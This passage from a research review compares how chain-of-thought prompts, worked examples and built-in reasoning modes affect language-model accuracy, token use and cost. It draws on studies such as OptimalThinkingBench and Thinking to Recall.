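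Besides average accuracy, they counted the questions that a model got right in all 25 tries, in at least 90% of them (23 tries) and in at least 51% (13 tries). The table shows how the results changed, in percentage points, when the prompt asked for steps instead of a direct answer.

| Model | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | significant fall |
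| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | between +4.4 and +11.7 | no significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 (not significant) | significant fall |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1 | no notable change |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9 | no notable change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

At the other thresholds, the only notable changes for reasoning models were that o4-mini gained 5.6 points at 51% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 7.1 points at 90%.

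The chain-of-thought prompt made ordinary models 5 to 15 seconds slower (35% to 600%) and reasoning models 10 to 20 seconds slower (20% to 80%). If an extra 10 seconds is at most 80% of the original time, the reasoning models' "direct" replies took at least 12 seconds. They were evidently still reasoning, so the test measures what the prompt adds to built-in reasoning. It raised the scores of o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3 points, which is rarely worth the extra time.

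Average accuracy can rise while the share of questions that are always right falls. Suppose a model that answers directly gets 40 of 100 questions right every time and the other 60 wrong every time. Both its average accuracy and its share of always-right questions are 40%. With chain-of-thought, suppose it gets each of the 40 easy questions right 98% of the time and each of the 60 hard ones 20% of the time:

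- Average accuracy: 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 20% = 51.2%
- Right in all 25 tries: 0.4 × 0.98²⁵ = 24.1%

The average rises by 11 points, but the share of questions the model always gets right falls by 16. That share probably falls because a chain of thought involves hundreds of random token choices, any of which can lead to a wrong answer on an easy question, while a direct answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter. The average matters most to people who ask a question once. The 51% threshold is more relevant to someone who takes a vote over repeated answers, since a vote tolerates occasional errors.

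Many of the ordinary models wrote out some reasoning even when the prompt didn't say how to answer. Meincke and colleagues found that asking these models for steps made little difference. Some of the gains in the table therefore come from comparing against an instruction that stopped the models from reasoning as they normally would.

The study covers one benchmark and models that developers have since replaced, but a larger test gave a similar result for reasoning models. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) added "Let's think step by step" to questions for Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on. On simple questions, the models wrote 10% more reasoning tokens and accuracy fell from 96.7% to 96.4%. On hard problems, accuracy went from 43.1% to 43.2%.

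### Worked examples lose their value

Early chain-of-thought prompts contained worked examples, which in 2022 gave better results than simply asking for steps. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on GSM8K and MATH with newer models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. These models had already learned to write out solutions during training, though they are not reasoning models.

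On GSM8K, strong models did as well or better without worked examples in most cases once the scoring program read the answer from the box the prompt asked for, and the few gains from examples were tiny. Examples had seemed to help at first because the standard program ignored the box and took the last number in the reply. Worked examples led the models to end their replies with the answer, so the program picked up the right number.

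Better examples made little difference. Examples written by DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model than those in the test, only occasionally beat the plain request. In most settings, replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" did little harm, so the models probably made little use of the examples' content.

Weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still gained from worked examples. Cheng and colleagues tested only mathematics, and models are trained on many solutions to mathematics problems. An example can still matter when the procedure is unfamiliar, as it did for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MuSR's team problems.

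### One model with its reasoning on and off

Comparing reasoning models with other models can mislead about whether trained reasoning helps beyond mathematics, because the models also differ in age, size and developer. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), reasoning models solved 19% of 201 Japanese riddles and other models solved 9%, but newer models also did better than older ones.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports that reasoning models scored about 2 points lower than other models on emotional support. The researchers first concluded that training in reasoning had made the models worse at it, but they withdrew the claim after 11 comparisons that switched reasoning on and off within the same model showed no effect.

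OptimalThinkingBench includes several comparisons of this kind. Half of the benchmark consists of simple questions from 72 fields and easy mathematics, and the other half consists of hard puzzles and competition mathematics. The table shows accuracy with reasoning off and on, and the number of tokens.

| Model | Simple questions, off → on | Reasoning tokens per simple question | Hard problems, off → on | Tokens per hard problem, off → on |
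|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0 → 93.8 | 1,519 | 6.9 → 29.2 | 1,943 → 13,072 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9 → 98.1 | 1,588 | 14.0 → 47.7 | 2,223 → 13,858 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 96.9 → 98.3 | 1,632 | 18.9 → 55.5 | 1,501 → 12,057 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4 → 99.3 | 706 | 32.1 → 58.3 | 2,229 → 14,035 |

The way the team chose the questions largely explains the contrast. They kept a simple general question only if a model without a reasoning mode answered it correctly in all eight attempts, and a type of puzzle only if a very small Qwen model with reasoning beat a very large one without it by more than 10 points. The benchmark therefore can't show how common either kind of question is. The hard problems are also all symbolic, so they provide no evidence about reasoning on other kinds of hard questions.

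All four models in the table made fewer mistakes on the simple questions when they reasoned, although Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues write that reasoning doesn't improve performance on them. Sonnet 4's error rate fell from 2.6% to 0.7%. For each additional correct answer, Sonnet 4 wrote about 37,000 more tokens on the simple questions (706 / 0.019) and 45,000 more on the hard ones. For the largest Qwen3 model, the figures were 117,000 and 29,000. An additional correct answer can therefore take more tokens on simple questions than on hard ones, but it didn't for Sonnet 4.

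The training experiment by Boizard and colleagues is better evidence on non-symbolic tasks. Reasoning helped on general questions, but less consistently when the models were trained only on mathematics problems. Compared with models trained on the same problems without reasoning, these reasoning models scored lower on open-ended general questions, by 11.2 points at 3 billion parameters, 6.1 at 7 billion and 1.6 at 14 billion. On multiple-choice general questions, they scored 6.6 points higher at 7 billion and 8.7 higher at 14 billion. Reasoning learned from mathematics alone seems to carry over to other subjects unevenly, and better in larger models.

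The benefit of reasoning also shrinks when the comparison accounts for compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model without reasoning matched a 3-billion-parameter model with reasoning while using a fifth as much training compute. On open-ended questions, reasoning was competitive in models with 7 billion or more parameters.

Small changes to a prompt can reverse the effect of the reasoning mode. On *SyntaxBench*, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.6-27B's score for recognizing palindromes from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered it when the prompt contained examples. With four examples, reasoning increased the share of true palindromes the model missed from 9% to 23%, while the model almost never mistook another string for a palindrome.

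Gemma 4 31B showed no difference between the two modes on the same benchmark's easier tasks, but that result is doubtful. The records show zero reasoning tokens for Gemma even with reasoning on, so it may not have reasoned. But they also show zero on several tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, so the records may be wrong.

Results on judgement tasks are mixed, as they were for commonsense and theory of mind. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a gain of about 5 points from Qwen3's reasoning mode, while a chain-of-thought prompt lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy from 30.0% to 27.4%. But on a second set of questions, Llama scored 12.8% without reasoning and 36.3% with it. Scores this low may reflect replies the software couldn't read. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models a graduate economics exam. Models that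 reasoned were more accurate overall, but no better protected against a red herring in the question.

### Reasoning as an aid to memory

The clearest gain outside mathematics is on questions that seem to need no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, without search, on two sets of 1,000 factual questions, nearly all of which ask for a single fact. All three models did better with reasoning on, and questions labelled as needing several steps gained no more than the rest.

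The team's main measure was the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The advantage of reasoning often grew with k, and in some cases reasoning nearly doubled the score. Accuracy on a single try also rose, but by less. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the knowledge stored in a model than about the benefit to users, who usually can't tell which of 100 answers is right.

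To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Single-try accuracy still rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra tokens themselves seem to be useful. In 2022, a row of dots didn't help LaMDA on GSM8K. The difference may be due to Gemini's training in reasoning or to the task, since recalling a fact doesn't require intermediate results as GSM8K's math problems do.

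Meaningless text never helped as much as real reasoning, and on one set its gain shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens. The rest of reasoning's benefit came largely from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. Turning reasoning off and putting a short list of those facts in the prompt recovered most of the gain. But chains that contained false facts were much more likely to end in a wrong answer.

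So reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, but it can help the model recall one it learned and would otherwise fail to produce. Qwen3 showed no such gain on the single-fact questions in the Chinese commonsense benchmark, perhaps because everyday facts are easier to recall.

A prompt may still help a reasoning model recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four such models on trivia and other factual questions, and concluded that they don't reason at their best on these by default. Adding "think step-by-step" helped, though it is unnecessary for mathematics and code. The difference makes sense if training on problems with checkable solutions taught the models how to calculate but not how to retrieve facts they had stored.

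### Reasoning for too long

One simple question in OptimalThinkingBench asks for the length in centimeters of a 1-meter steel rod. On questions like this, Magistral Small wrote an average of 3,303 reasoning tokens and was 95.7% accurate, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote an average of 154 and was 97.1% accurate.

The models often responded to superficial features of a question. They reasoned longer when the answer was a number, even when the question asked for a simple fact. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question led to about 42 more tokens.

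Wrong answers often come with longer reasoning. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong replies were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones. Length may not cause the mistakes, since harder questions produce both longer replies and more mistakes. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, the difference in length depended on the difficulty of the question. On GPQA Diamond questions of medium difficulty, the largest DeepSeek-R1 model used 16,000 tokens when wrong and 10,900 when right. On hard questions, it used 17,900 whether it was right or wrong.

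When Boizard and colleagues cut off replies that reached a length threshold, the lost accuracy cancelled out the benefit of the saved computation.

### Choosing when to reason

Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues tested several ways to save tokens on easy questions without losing accuracy on hard ones. Each row of the table compares a model using one of these methods with the same model reasoning as usual. The first three methods retrain or modify the model, and the last two leave it unchanged.

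| Method | Tokens, simple | Accuracy, simple | Tokens, hard | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on Qwen3-8B: reward for controlling length | −45% | −0.6 | −65% | −13.1 |
| Merging Qwen3-8B with another model that writes at a different length | −36% | −0.5 | −15% | −1.2 |
| AdaptThink on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: reward for skipping unneeded reasoning | −82% | −0.7 | −13% | +1.8 |
| Router on Qwen3 models | −43% | −1.1 | −8% | −4.2 |
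| Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink | −23% | 0.0 | −6% | −1.1 |

AdaptThink had the best results, but its reported saving on non-mathematical questions was only 37%. The instruction not to overthink saved less than the other methods but is easy to try.

A router is a separate model that reads each question and turns reasoning on or off. Its value depends on the mix of questions. Suppose nine questions in ten are like the simple ones and one is like the hard ones. Always reasoning takes about 3,800 tokens per question and gives 91.9% accuracy. Using the router takes about 3,000 tokens and gives 90.5%, so it saves about a fifth of the tokens but loses 1.4 points of accuracy. The saving is modest because the hard questions use most of the tokens, and the router usually leaves reasoning on for those.

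The team also calculated what a perfect router would achieve, defining it as one that turns reasoning off for every simple question and on for every hard one. That definition is questionable because, although the router saves all the reasoning tokens on the simple set, its accuracy there is 2.5 points lower than with reasoning on. A better ideal would turn reasoning on whenever it changes a wrong answer into a right one, though nobody can know in advance when it will.

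When there is no time for reasoning, a change to the prompt may recover a little accuracy. *Post-Reasoning* tells a model to state its answer first and justify it afterwards. The software can stop the reply after the answer, so the model need not generate the justification. Accuracy rose in 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B went from 19.8% to 28.7% on a school mathematics competition, but only from 34.3% to 35.8% on GSM8K. Most of the gains were a few points or less, far below those from reasoning before the answer.

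### Current settings and prices

Many models from 2025 and early 2026 can run without reasoning. *The Average Patient* (2026), a study of simulated psychiatric patients, used 17 models and could turn reasoning off in all but one:

- GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 don't reason by default.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 have a setting of "none".
- GPT-5 mini produced no reasoning tokens at its "minimal" setting.
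- Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't accept a limit of zero, so the team used the lowest it allows, 128 tokens.

The newest flagship models from three leading developers no longer let users turn reasoning off. Some models also decide how much to reason. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* names Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as examples and recommends telling them to "think hard", but it bases this advice on only an informal test. In ReasonBENCH, though, more reasoning didn't make scores steadier.

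Developers have generally charged for reasoning tokens at the same rate as other output, even when the user can't see them. The table applies Anthropic's late-2026 output prices to the token counts of Claude Sonnet 4 on OptimalThinkingBench. Newer models may use more or fewer tokens than Sonnet 4 did.

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Simple question (706 tokens) | Hard problem (14,035 tokens) |
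|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | 0.04 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 0.7 cents | 14 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 1.4 cents | 28 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | 2.8 cents | 56 cents |

At Sonnet 5.5's price, one reply to a hard problem costs more than the 9.5 cents for the earlier example of a vote over 40 short chains of thought. The user also waits much longer than for chains that run in parallel, because writing 14,035 tokens at 50 tokens per second takes almost five minutes.
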